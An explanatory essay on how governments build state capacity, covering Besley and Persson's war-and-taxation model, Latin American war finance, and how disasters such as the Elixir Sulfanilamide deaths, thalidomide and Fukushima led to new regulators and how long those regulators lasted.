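Approval ratings measure support for a leader, but a government needs tax auditors, judges and property registers before it can use that support. *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats these as investments that a government pays for today and that benefit whoever is in power tomorrow. Besley and Persson model when a self-interested government would pay for them.

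The model has two periods and two groups, each half the population. One group governs in the first period. It learns how badly the country needs public goods such as defence, sets taxes and spending, and decides how much to invest in capacity that will be usable only in the second period. The other group may take power before the second period, and whichever group then governs uses the capacity it inherits.

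How the next government will spend its revenue depends on how much the country needs public goods. If the need is great, as in a war, whichever group governs would spend all the revenue on them. Besley and Persson call this a common-interest state, where "state" means a situation. In what they call a redistributive state, the need is small, and the governing group taxes the other group as heavily as it can and gives the proceeds to its own members.

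The government chooses two kinds of capacity. Legal capacity covers the courts and registers that support private markets. Fiscal capacity is the highest share of income that the government is able to tax, since people can hide the rest in the informal economy. Besley and Persson give this condition for the best investment in fiscal capacity:

w(π₂)[E(λ₂) − 1] ≤ λ₁Fτ(τ₂ − τ₁)

| Symbol | Meaning |
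|---|---|
| τ₁, τ₂ | Fiscal capacity in the first and second periods |
| π₂ | Legal capacity in the second period |
| w(π₂) | Income per person in the second period, which rises with legal capacity |
| λ₁ | Value to the government of one more unit of revenue now |
| E(λ₂) | The value it expects one more unit of revenue to have in the second period |
| Fτ | The cost of adding a little more fiscal capacity, which rises with the amount added |

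The left-hand side is the gain from being able to tax a little more. Each unit of extra revenue is worth E(λ₂) to the government but takes one unit of private consumption from taxpayers, which is why 1 is subtracted. The right-hand side is the cost of investing, weighted by how much the government needs its money now. A government that invests does so until the two sides are equal. If E(λ₂) is 1 or less, it invests nothing in fiscal capacity.

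The political part of the argument is in the formula for E(λ₂):

E(λ₂) = φαH + (1 − φ) × 2[(1 − θ) − γ(1 − 2θ)]

Here φ is the probability of a common-interest state, such as war, in the second period, αH is the value of public goods in that state, and γ is the probability that the opposition takes power. Political institutions force a government to give the opposition's interests a weight of θ, which runs from 0 for an unconstrained autocrat to ½ for a government that treats both groups equally. The 2 appears because the governing group is half the population, so each unit of revenue per head provides two units for each of its members.

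In an invented example, income per person is 1, legal capacity is fixed, θ is 0.25 and αH is 3. Adding fiscal capacity costs 5(τ₂ − τ₁)², so the marginal cost is 10 times the increase. In peacetime the government would give any spare revenue to its own supporters, so λ₁ is 2(1 − θ), or 1.5. During a war λ₁ is αH, or 3.

With a 50% risk of war and a 40% chance of losing power, E(λ₂) is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2(0.75 − 0.4 × 0.5), which comes to 2.05. The increase in fiscal capacity is then (2.05 − 1) ÷ (1.5 × 10) = 0.07, so the government becomes able to tax another 7% of national income. Changing the risks gives the following results:

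| Situation in the first period | Future risk of war (φ) | Chance of losing power (γ) | E(λ₂) | Rise in fiscal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10% | 40% | 1.29 | 1.9 points |
| Peace | 10% | 80% | 0.93 | None |
| Peace | 50% | 40% | 2.05 | 7.0 points |
| Peace | 50% | 80% | 1.85 | 5.7 points |
| War | 50% | 40% | 2.05 | 3.5 points |
| War | 10% | 40% | 1.29 | 1.0 point |

A government that expects to lose power won't build a new tax system when war is unlikely, because its opponents would use the system against the government's supporters. If war is likely, it invests almost as much as a secure government would, because its supporters and opponents both want an army and it matters less who will collect the taxes.

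The last two rows show that a war already under way reduces investment by making money scarce, unless it also makes people expect more wars. In the example, a government fighting what it believes to be an isolated war invests about half as much as it would in peacetime. In this model, a present shock builds capacity only by raising the expected future value of public goods.

Besley and Persson extend the result beyond defence to any national programme that serves a common interest, such as a universal health service. They also find that fiscal and legal capacity reinforce each other when the expected future value of public funds, E(λ₂), is above 1. Better courts raise incomes, which makes the power to tax more valuable, and a government that can tax more has a stronger reason to raise incomes.

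### Threats that unite and threats that divide

A civil war has the opposite effect on investment. In an extension of their model, Besley and Persson let both groups raise armies to fight for control of the government. When public goods are valuable enough, neither group fights, because both would spend the revenue in the same way. In a redistributive state, the group in power can spend the revenue on itself, which gives both groups a reason to fight. If revenue is high compared with wages, perhaps because the country exports oil, both sides arm because soldiers are cheap and there is a lot to win. At intermediate levels of revenue relative to wages, only the government arms, and it uses its army to repress the opposition.

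A greater risk of civil war reduces investment in state capacity in two ways. A government that has to hire soldiers at the market wage gains less from policies that raise wages. And where the alternative to civil war is repression, an uprising makes the government more likely to lose office, so it has less reason to build capacity that its successor would inherit. Besley and Persson prove these results for a country whose future is certain to be redistributive. They also note that a government close to the threshold for peace might instead invest heavily to raise wages enough to reach it.

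High political turnover has a similar effect without any fighting. Besley and Persson describe a trap in which each government leaves the tax system weak because it expects its rivals to inherit it. Their example of the reverse is Britain after the revolution of 1688. *The Origins of State Capacity*, another of their papers on the theory, reports that taxes rose from 16% to 20% of GDP while the Whig party dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759. The Whigs could expect to use the tax system they built. The same tax administration helped Britain raise 36% of GDP in taxes between 1803 and 1812, during the wars with Napoleon.

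The distinction between common-interest and divisive threats doesn't exactly match the one between foreign and domestic threats. *External threats, political turnover and fiscal capacity*, a later theoretical paper, points out that many countries have split into factions under foreign attack instead of uniting, sometimes to the point of civil war. Some groups may have less to lose from defeat than others, or may even prefer the invader. The French response to COVID-19 is a milder example, in which party divisions persisted despite a common danger.

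The model suggests two tests for a regulator of dangerous technology: whether the opposition would accept the government holding the new powers, and whether the government would accept leaving them to the opposition. An office that tests vaccines could pass both. An office with broad powers over what people may publish online would probably fail, since each party would expect the other to use it to target its supporters. Even if a disaster frightened everyone, the parties might still be unwilling to create that office.

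### War and taxation in Europe

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known historical version of the argument, which is that European states grew strong because they had to pay for wars. Early rulers had limited powers to tax, no professional civil service and mostly mercenary armies. Those who could not raise money lost territory or disappeared, and the survivors built tax offices. *Blood and Debt*, a 2002 book by the sociologist Miguel Centeno, sets out how war is supposed to raise a state's capacity to tax: it creates a need for money, temporarily weakens the social groups that would resist, gives officials a single purpose to organise around, and provides an army that can help collect taxes.

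The history of income tax fits Besley and Persson's argument well. Britain introduced an income tax in the budget of 1798 to fight France, and in 1944 began requiring employers to deduct it from wages. The United States first taxed incomes in 1861, during its civil war, and founded its revenue service as a result. Sweden introduced an income tax in 1861 and expanded it in 1903, both times to pay for its armed forces. Sweden was not at war, so it is useful evidence for Besley and Persson that the prospect of war was enough. The American case fits less easily because the war was a civil war, though one could reply that each side had its own government and territory, and that its people faced a common enemy.

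To test the theory more widely, Besley and Persson calculated the share of years between 1816 (or independence, if later) and 1975 that each country spent fighting an external war. The average was about 3%. They compared these shares with measures of state capacity from recent decades. Countries that had spent more years at war collect more income tax and more tax overall, rely less on customs duties, which are easy to collect at a port, and have more private lending and better protection of property. Legal protection for investors, however, showed no link with war.

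The evidence is weaker than this list suggests. When Besley and Persson compared countries only with others in the same region, some of the correlations shrank, which means that much of the pattern comes from the difference between western Europe and regions such as Africa. These regions differ in many ways besides their wars. States that lost wars and vanished are missing from the data, which makes war look better for states than it was. A country with a good tax system can also afford to fight more often. Besley and Persson acknowledge these problems and do not claim to have shown causation.

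Using yearly tax revenue data, Yasar (2020) found that in wars lasting more than a year, the tax share of GDP tended to grow faster towards the end of the war in every country except the United States. According to Yasar, Besley and Persson's models cannot produce this pattern, and explaining it requires a model with more than two periods. Besley and Persson's data begin in the nineteenth century. Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2018) report that scholars agree mass warfare greatly expanded taxation in the twentieth century but still dispute its effect in the nineteenth.

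### Limited wars and foreign loans

That dispute centres on Latin America, whose countries fought repeatedly in the nineteenth century, yet mostly ended it with weak tax systems. In an earlier article, also titled *Blood and Debt* (1997), Centeno used data from 11 of them to argue that war does not always strengthen states. The effect depends on whether a government can get money from abroad, already has an organisation that can tax, and has powerful social groups as allies. European rulers had often established control at home before they went to war. Many Latin American governments had not, and they had to pay for wars before they had any means of collecting the money.

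The scale of the fighting mattered too. A total war requires a government to mobilise the whole population, which changes what citizens owe the state and what they can ask of it. Latin American wars were mostly limited, and they left governments with debts but no better way to pay them. Stuenkel (2016), in a review of *Blood and Debt*, quotes Centeno's conclusion that limited wars "rarely leave positive institutional legacies and often have long-term costs".

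In *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, the political scientist Didac Queralt develops a general theory of war finance that separates wars governments paid for with taxes from wars they paid for with foreign loans. A government that pays for a war with taxes must learn to assess people's wealth and check that they pay. It may also have to share power with taxpayers, which gives them something in return for their money and less reason to dismantle the tax system in peacetime.

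A loan could in principle have the same effect later, because the government would need taxes to repay it. But Queralt argues that many borrowers stopped paying. In the settlement, lenders wrote off the debt or took another source of state revenue in exchange, so the government never had to build a tax office. Countries that funded their wars domestically now have higher tax revenue and stronger tax bureaucracies than those that borrowed abroad, and some have stronger democratic institutions.

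Recent work challenges Centeno on the facts. *How War Made the State*, an article on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, points out that Latin American governments often defaulted, lost access to foreign lenders and faced naval blockades. They could not count on loans in wartime, so they had to tax and repress at home. In *Bringing War Back In*, the political scientist Luis Schenoni argues that international wars did start state-building in the region, but that it continued or stalled depending on the war's result, because victory gave the new taxes and officials legitimacy while defeat discredited them.

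*Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) explains that Latin America is a good place to test whether war strengthens states, because the countries that fought there in the late nineteenth century all survived with fairly stable borders. In Europe many of the losers disappeared, so researchers can't study how they developed after defeat. If Schenoni is right, studies of Europe have overstated how much war strengthens states by observing mainly the winners.

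Schenoni's and Queralt's accounts are both consistent with the idea that a government builds capacity when it has to raise resources at home. Schenoni adds that the public must also think the effort succeeded. This fits the later stage of the COVID-19 rally, when trust depended on performance, and Higgs's view that emergency measures survive if people credit them with ending the emergency.

### Whether a rally lasts long enough

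The median American rally lasted 16 weeks. An agency that takes five years to recruit and train its inspectors needs five annual budgets, and legislators would pass at most one of them during a typical rally. The rest would depend on ordinary politics, in which other programmes compete for the money and companies that object to inspection have had time to organise.

A rally also seems to change few of the beliefs that might support an agency in the longer run. The number of Americans who identified with the president's party did not rise lastingly after September 2001, and the lockdowns of 2020 did not shift people's positions on the left–right scale. In these surveys, people became more favorable toward the government in office without changing their politics, whereas Higgs holds that crises enlarge government mainly by changing what people think it should do. The European survey covers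 only a few weeks, so it cannot rule out a slow change of the kind Higgs describes.

A short rally can have long effects if politicians use it to obtain something that lasts, such as a statute (as in Higgs's ratchet) or seats in a legislature. Bush campaigned hard in the elections of November 2002 and, as Hetherington and Nelson describe, turned them into a referendum on himself. His party gained seats in both houses of Congress, which no president's party had done at its first midterm since 1934. Trust in government had by then fallen nearly to its old level, but the new members of Congress had terms of two or six years.

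Money for later years is harder to secure, and probably depends more on the expected threat than on the public mood. American defence spending stayed high in the 1950s, long after the rallies of the 1940s had ended, because politicians of both parties expected the Cold War to continue. When that expectation disappears, a government can lose capacity it already has. Parliament abolished Britain's income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo, and did without one until 1842. Besley and Persson's model leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that capacity never decays once a government has paid for it.

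A government facing a dangerous technology could also avoid building capacity, as wartime borrowers did. After an accident, it could hire consultants to investigate, or rely on the companies' tests, instead of training its own inspectors. That would be quicker and cheaper in the first year, but when the contracts ended, the government would have little more expertise than before the accident.

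## How disasters create new regulators

Some governments use the months after a disaster to build a lasting regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to keep untested drugs off the market in 1938, eight months after a medicine began killing its users, and it still has that power. Because rallies in public support fade quickly, much depends on what officials had prepared before the disaster.

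### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in 1984. He divided policymaking into three streams of activity (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the politics stream contains the balance of parties, the demands of interest groups and the public mood as politicians perceive it.

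A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians coincide, making large change possible, though most windows close before anyone uses them. Specialists usually have to write the proposal in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can draft one.

Kingdon thought that problems often need a push to get noticed. One kind of push is what he called a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition so that researchers could measure these events. Under his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms or threatens a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.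 DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread everywhere over many months.

A disaster can lead to a working regulator in several steps. People suffer visible harm, and journalists and politicians ask whose fault it was. If they blame a gap in the law, and somebody has already written a proposal to close it, legislators can vote on the proposal while the attention lasts. The new agency then spends years hiring staff and writing rules, mostly after the public has lost interest.

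Blaming the victims can stop a disaster from leading to a new regulator. In 1930 a contaminated ginger extract called "jake", which Americans drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed thousands of people. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy, neighbours and even some victims blamed the victims' own irresponsibility. An association that claimed 30,000 injured members asked for federal compensation and got none. Two partners in the firm responsible received fines and probation, and one later went to prison, but public policy did not change.

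### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Seven years later another poisoned liquid had very different results. Doctors gave sulfanilamide, a new and effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. Ballentine (1981) describes what followed in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's magazine. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test its safety, which the law did not require.

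Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" from early September. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks with kidney failure, vomiting and convulsions. Counts of the dead vary, but the historian Suzanne Junod (2018) gives 107 in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*.

The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to work on recovering the drug. They tracked down Massengill's 200 salesmen and read 20,000 sales slips in one establishment. A doctor in South Carolina said none of his patients had died, but an inspector asked around the town and found a bottle with the doctor's label on a fresh grave. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had distributed. Junod reports an estimate that the full amount could have killed more than 4,000 people.

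The agency therefore had capable staff before it had adequate powers. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, selling a poisonous medicine was legal if the label was accurate. The FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. The company paid a $26,000 fine, and its owner insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product".

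### The bill that was already in Congress

By 1937 a bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress for four years. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had persuaded Rexford Tugwell, an official in the new Roosevelt administration, that the old law was beyond repair. Tugwell got the president's permission for a new one, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. Copeland later admitted that he had not read all of it. The fullest account of the struggle is David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, warned readers that his role made him a biased judge.

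The opposition was well organised. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict those seizures. Apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. Publishers worried about their advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertisements, lobbied against sharing that job with the FDA, and in June 1936 the House defeated a compromise by 190 to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

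After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed it on 5 May 1938 without debate. A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June.

Approval before sale became the most important part of the law, but it was not in the bill pending before the disaster. The economist Marc Law points out that no food and drug bill before 1938 had required it. Cavers thought it quite possible that the elixir would have killed people even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. Those versions would have given the FDA clearer grounds to seize the drug, but only after Massengill had sold it. The drafters in 1933 were told to work within the existing system, in which the FDA acted against products already on sale. Looking back in 1938, Cavers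 thought that Congress would never have accepted general licensing, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific problems.

The deaths had much less influence on the older disputes. In March 1938, five months after newspapers had reported the poisonings, Congress left food and drug advertising to the FTC, with penalties that Cavers considered too weak. The apple growers won a special right to challenge regulations in court, though negotiators from the two chambers then softened it. The disaster hastened a law that was likely anyway, since Cavers had seldom doubted that Congress would pass one. It also added a power that the earlier bills had lacked.

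### How the FDA shaped the story

The belief that tragedies cause regulation is so familiar that few people had tested it. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) called it a "commonplace assertion" and went back to the archives on the 1938 law. They complained that the idea "remains virtually unexamined in empirical and historical analyses" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017, *Recalibrating risk*). According to a review in the magazine Asterisk, *Reputation and Power*, Daniel Carpenter's 2010 history of the FDA, concluded that the main cause of the new powers was the FDA itself and its allies in Congress, who told the public what the deaths meant.

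The agency had done this for years. Federal law barred it from spending public money to influence Congress, but it could exhibit harmful products that the 1906 law failed to control. The exhibits included a worthless diabetes cure and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors", and Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, wrote a book with a similar title that helped win over women's organisations.

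Newspapers at first played down the elixir deaths, presenting them as a matter of black southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Keith Whittington's review of Carpenter's history in Reason. The coverage changed after the secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the drug for a sore throat. Congress had asked Wallace for a full account. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, his report included the girl's picture and a letter from her family, and treated the deaths as avoidable under a better law. Campbell told the public that he had been able to act only on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

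Lamb's papers, which Junod examined, describe a rumour that Hollywood was planning a film about the disaster with Shirley Temple as a dying child. Lamb hinted that somebody had made up the film to pressure the last opponents in the Senate.

The size of the public reaction is uncertain. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, says a public outcry carried the bill through Congress. But Cavers, writing five months after it became law, thought only a small fraction of the public knew of it. He counted one front-page story on the bill in the *New York Times* in five years, prompted by a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage largely on the press's fear of losing advertisements. The reaction of legislators and organised women's groups probably mattered more than general public anger.

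Carpenter argues persuasively that the agency was important, but it could not have won reform alone. Between 1933 and the autumn of 1937, the FDA had its exhibition, a sympathetic president and allies in both chambers, but still no law. The deaths gave it an argument its opponents could not easily answer. The jake poisonings suggest that a disaster is not enough either, unless officials can use it to argue for a particular reform. But the jake victims had drunk illegal alcohol, which made them harder to defend than children with sore throats.

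The statute was modest. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models that draws on this history, notes that the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug and could not demand proof that a drug worked. The agency expanded its powers in practice over the next two decades. It worked with university scientists and company researchers to define a safety test, and large controlled studies gradually replaced doctors' testimonials. It also created a class of drugs that patients could buy only with a prescription.

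### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. The drug harmed few American babies because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it under the 1938 law.

Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug reform bill, which the FDA had helped draft, but it was failing in Congress. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published an article presenting Kelsey as a heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had given the newspaper the story, and calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

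The 1962 drug law was a poor match for the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had been able to stop it with its existing powers. The law's central change was to make companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The FDA also gained 180 days to reject a drug, more control over clinical trials, access to company records, and the authority over prescription drug advertising that it had failed to win from the FTC in 1938. The politicians who wanted these powers had prepared the measures for other reasons and used the alarm over thalidomide to pass them.

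### Air traffic, nuclear power and offshore oil

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people aboard. Both pilots were flying by sight in airspace where controllers had no duty to keep aircraft apart. The White House had already commissioned studies of air traffic because jets were about to enter service, and in 1957 its adviser Edward Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency. Congress first set up a temporary board. Two collisions between airliners and military jets in April and May 1958 killed another 61 people, and a senator introduced a bill to create the full agency the day after the second. Eisenhower signed it in August, 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. This case fits well with what DeLeo and colleagues report, that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem and seldom after a single event.

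The new Federal Aviation Agency, later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took over thousands of air traffic controllers and technicians from its predecessor. It also gained authority, previously shared among several bodies, over airspace used by military and civilian aircraft.

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was only four years old. Congress had created it to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, not in response to a reactor disaster. After the accident, a presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single head. President Carter kept the five-member commission but strengthened the chairman's powers. The NRC required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and extended a recent programme that stationed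 inspectors permanently at nuclear plants.

In December 1979 the electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each nuclear plant using experienced staff from other plants. The utilities' shared insurer considers the results when it sets premiums, so owners of badly run plants pay more. INPO can draw on more practical experience than most governments can hire, but it keeps its plant evaluations confidential and is funded by the industry. It makes society better able to correct a dangerous plant but adds little to state capacity.

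The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed eleven workers and caused an 87-day oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The interior secretary ordered the agency split up within a month, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety. The split happened quickly because it needed no vote in Congress, but Congress never passed a broad new law on offshore safety. The new safety bureau also had to compete with oil companies for engineers, and did not finish its main well-control rule until 2016.

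### Fukushima and Japan's new regulator

Before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An inquiry commissioned by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had served the industry's interests. Parliament replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. The new regulator was placed under the environment ministry, and its five commissioners make decisions independently.

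Unlike its predecessor, the authority had clear legal power to apply new safety standards to old reactors. It issued those standards in July 2013, and no reactor could restart without meeting them. Most of its first employees came from the agency it replaced, so at first it was more independent but not much more expert. In 2014 it absorbed a government body of technical specialists, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000. It refused a restart for the first time in November 2024, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

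| Disaster | Time until new law or body | Main change | Already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 8 months | Safety approval before a drug's sale | Skilled inspectors and a general reform bill |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn 1961 | 10 months | Proof that drugs work | A bill the FDA had helped to draft |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 26 months | One agency for civil and military airspace | Controllers and earlier planning studies |
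| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 8 months | INPO and stricter NRC requirements | The NRC and a new programme of resident inspectors |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 17 months | Safety separated from leasing | The old agency's inspectors |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 18 months | Independence and power over old reactors | The old agency's staff and technical specialists |

The thalidomide and Grand Canyon cases are the clearest examples of a disaster bringing into use capacity that people had already prepared. The elixir deaths also got a stalled bill passed, but they led to a legal power that the bill had lacked. INPO is the closest example of new capacity, because the industry had no comparable inspectorate before 1979. Japan's regulator gained real independence and authority, but most of its expertise came from people who already worked for the government. None of these disasters produced a large body of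 trained government specialists within a year or two.

These cases show how a disaster can create a regulator, but not how often this happens, because they were selected for the reforms that followed. Balleisen and colleagues selected cases in a similar way for their studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They say that some crises produce no significant regulation, and that some regulation, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990, arrives without a crisis.

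### How long the new regulators last

The drug approval system has lasted more than eighty years and grew stronger for much of that time. Companies have paid fees to help fund reviews of their drugs since 1992, and the FDA's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. But Asterisk's reviewer, a former FDA employee, reports that by 2025 the agency had lost an estimated 15% of its employees, including many of its most experienced leaders. Its political leadership was also overruling staff decisions. Congress had not repealed the FDA's power to approve drugs, but the agency had lost expertise and independence.

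The NRC faced similar pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. In Japan, a 2023 law moved the limit on reactor lifetimes from the nuclear safety statute to one that the industry ministry administers. One of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's five commissioners voted against the change. The decision to split up the American offshore regulator has a weaker legal basis than any of these reforms, because an interior secretary ordered it and a later one could reverse it by another order.

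An agency can also keep its powers and overlook the hazard it was created to control. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in the previous three years. The FAA had records of these incidents but had not recognised the danger in time.

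The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a harder test, because its founders designed it to survive political attack. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed such an agency in 2007, before the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress created it in July 2010. It took over duties from seven existing agencies. The Federal Reserve funded it without a yearly vote in Congress, and the president could dismiss its director only for serious cause.

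The Supreme Court removed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) director's protection from dismissal in 2020, though it upheld the bureau's funding arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all work, and in April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the 1,700 employees. Courts blocked the dismissals for much of the year. In July Congress lowered the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Fourteen years after it opened, the CFPB still had most of its legal duties but was struggling to keep the staff and money to carry them out.

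Support from regulated companies may explain part of the difference between the CFPB and the FDA. Many banks and lenders opposed the CFPB from the beginning. Drug companies also fought the FDA's powers, but they later built their research around the trials it requires and gave regulatory specialists a central role. FDA approval also helps them sell drugs, and when the agency began losing staff in 2025, pharmaceutical companies were among those who worried.

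## How often disasters change policy, and how good the changes are

The table above includes only disasters that were followed by reforms, which creates a selection problem. Suppose that 100 industrial disasters occur and ten lead to a new regulator. A historian who studies those ten regulators will find a disaster behind each one, and may conclude that disasters reliably produce regulators. Starting from the full list of disasters would show that only one in ten did.

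The OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025) identifies the recurrence of serious accidents as the main driver of new chemical safety rules. That could be true even if most accidents led to no new rules.

Academic research has the same bias. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found that 85% reported a change in policy outputs, such as a new policy instrument or an adjustment to an old one. That figure isn't the share of crises that change policy, because the review searched for articles that mention a crisis together with policymaking or policy change, and scholars have less reason to write such an article about a crisis after which nothing happened.

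### Counting from the disasters

Researchers can avoid the problem by starting with the disasters and looking up what governments did next. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They used progress reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations plan for reducing losses from natural disasters. The plan listed 22 activities, and governments scored their own progress on each from 1 to 5.

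Nohrstedt and colleagues measured how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They also tallied the country's natural disasters in 2007–2011 and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is ordinary in one country can be a national shock in another.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those that had just been through an unusually bad few years of disasters reported no more than the others. If disasters cause reform, the harder-hit countries should have improved the most. The correlation between disaster severity and reported progress was very weak and slightly negative, and controlling for national income, starting scores and type of hazard made no real difference.

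Countries varied widely. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their usual level, mainly from earthquakes in 2010 and 2011 respectively. Chile's score then rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise, while Japan's did not change.

Japan's score also shows that an index can miss major reforms. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in those years, but that hardly counts in a score for natural-disaster policy. Governments also score their own work, and an average over 22 activities can hide one large reform. All 85 countries had some disasters in the period, so the result concerns whether worse disasters bring more reform, not how countries that had a disaster compare with countries that had none.

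*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 steps that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019 to adapt to climate change and other hazards. Overall, the number and severity of disasters had a limited effect on the steps cities took, and deaths made almost no difference.

Economic losses mattered more, but only in some countries. In countries with high political stability and meritocracy, cities that had suffered larger losses took more steps against the kind of disaster they had just experienced. Losses had no significant effect in countries that scored low on both. Cities that had been through more disasters took fewer steps against other kinds of hazard. For example, a city that keeps flooding may build flood defences and put off planning for heatwaves.

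The cities that learned from disasters were mostly in countries that already had substantial state capacity, which counts somewhat against the idea that shocks build it. These countries are also richer and have more property to lose, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of good government from that of wealth.

### Attention without new laws

Climate policy shows that public alarm does not always lead to legislation. Rowan (2022), in *Extreme weather and climate policy*, examined temperature shocks and natural disasters between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither led to reforms to limit climate change. According to his university's summary, *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), he looked for reforms in the three years after each event and did not find even the easier measures, such as extra money for climate projects. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather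 Events Change Climate Policy?* describes an analysis of national policies from 2008 to 2017 that did find an effect, though it appeared to be short-lived.

Politicians may not even talk about the problem. In *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties’ Environmental Attention*, Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues (2024) used software to classify more than 260,000 press releases from European parties. After extreme weather, only Green parties gave more attention to the environment. The researchers, quoted in an LSE article, found this worrying because they had chosen severe, deadly events in a region where voters already cared about the environment, and because issuing a press release takes far less time than passing a law.

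Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, offer an explanation for why a government might do less to prevent disasters after one has happened, even though the public is more worried. In their model, a disaster makes voters more afraid of future disasters, so they value prevention more. But it also destroys part of the country's output and creates an urgent need to rebuild, which makes money, administrative effort and political attention scarcer. If this second effect is larger than the first, the government does less about prevention.

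The model also suggests that the worst disasters may be the least productive. Rebuilding costs rise with severity, but once people already think another disaster is likely, the value they place on a further small reduction in risk can stop rising.

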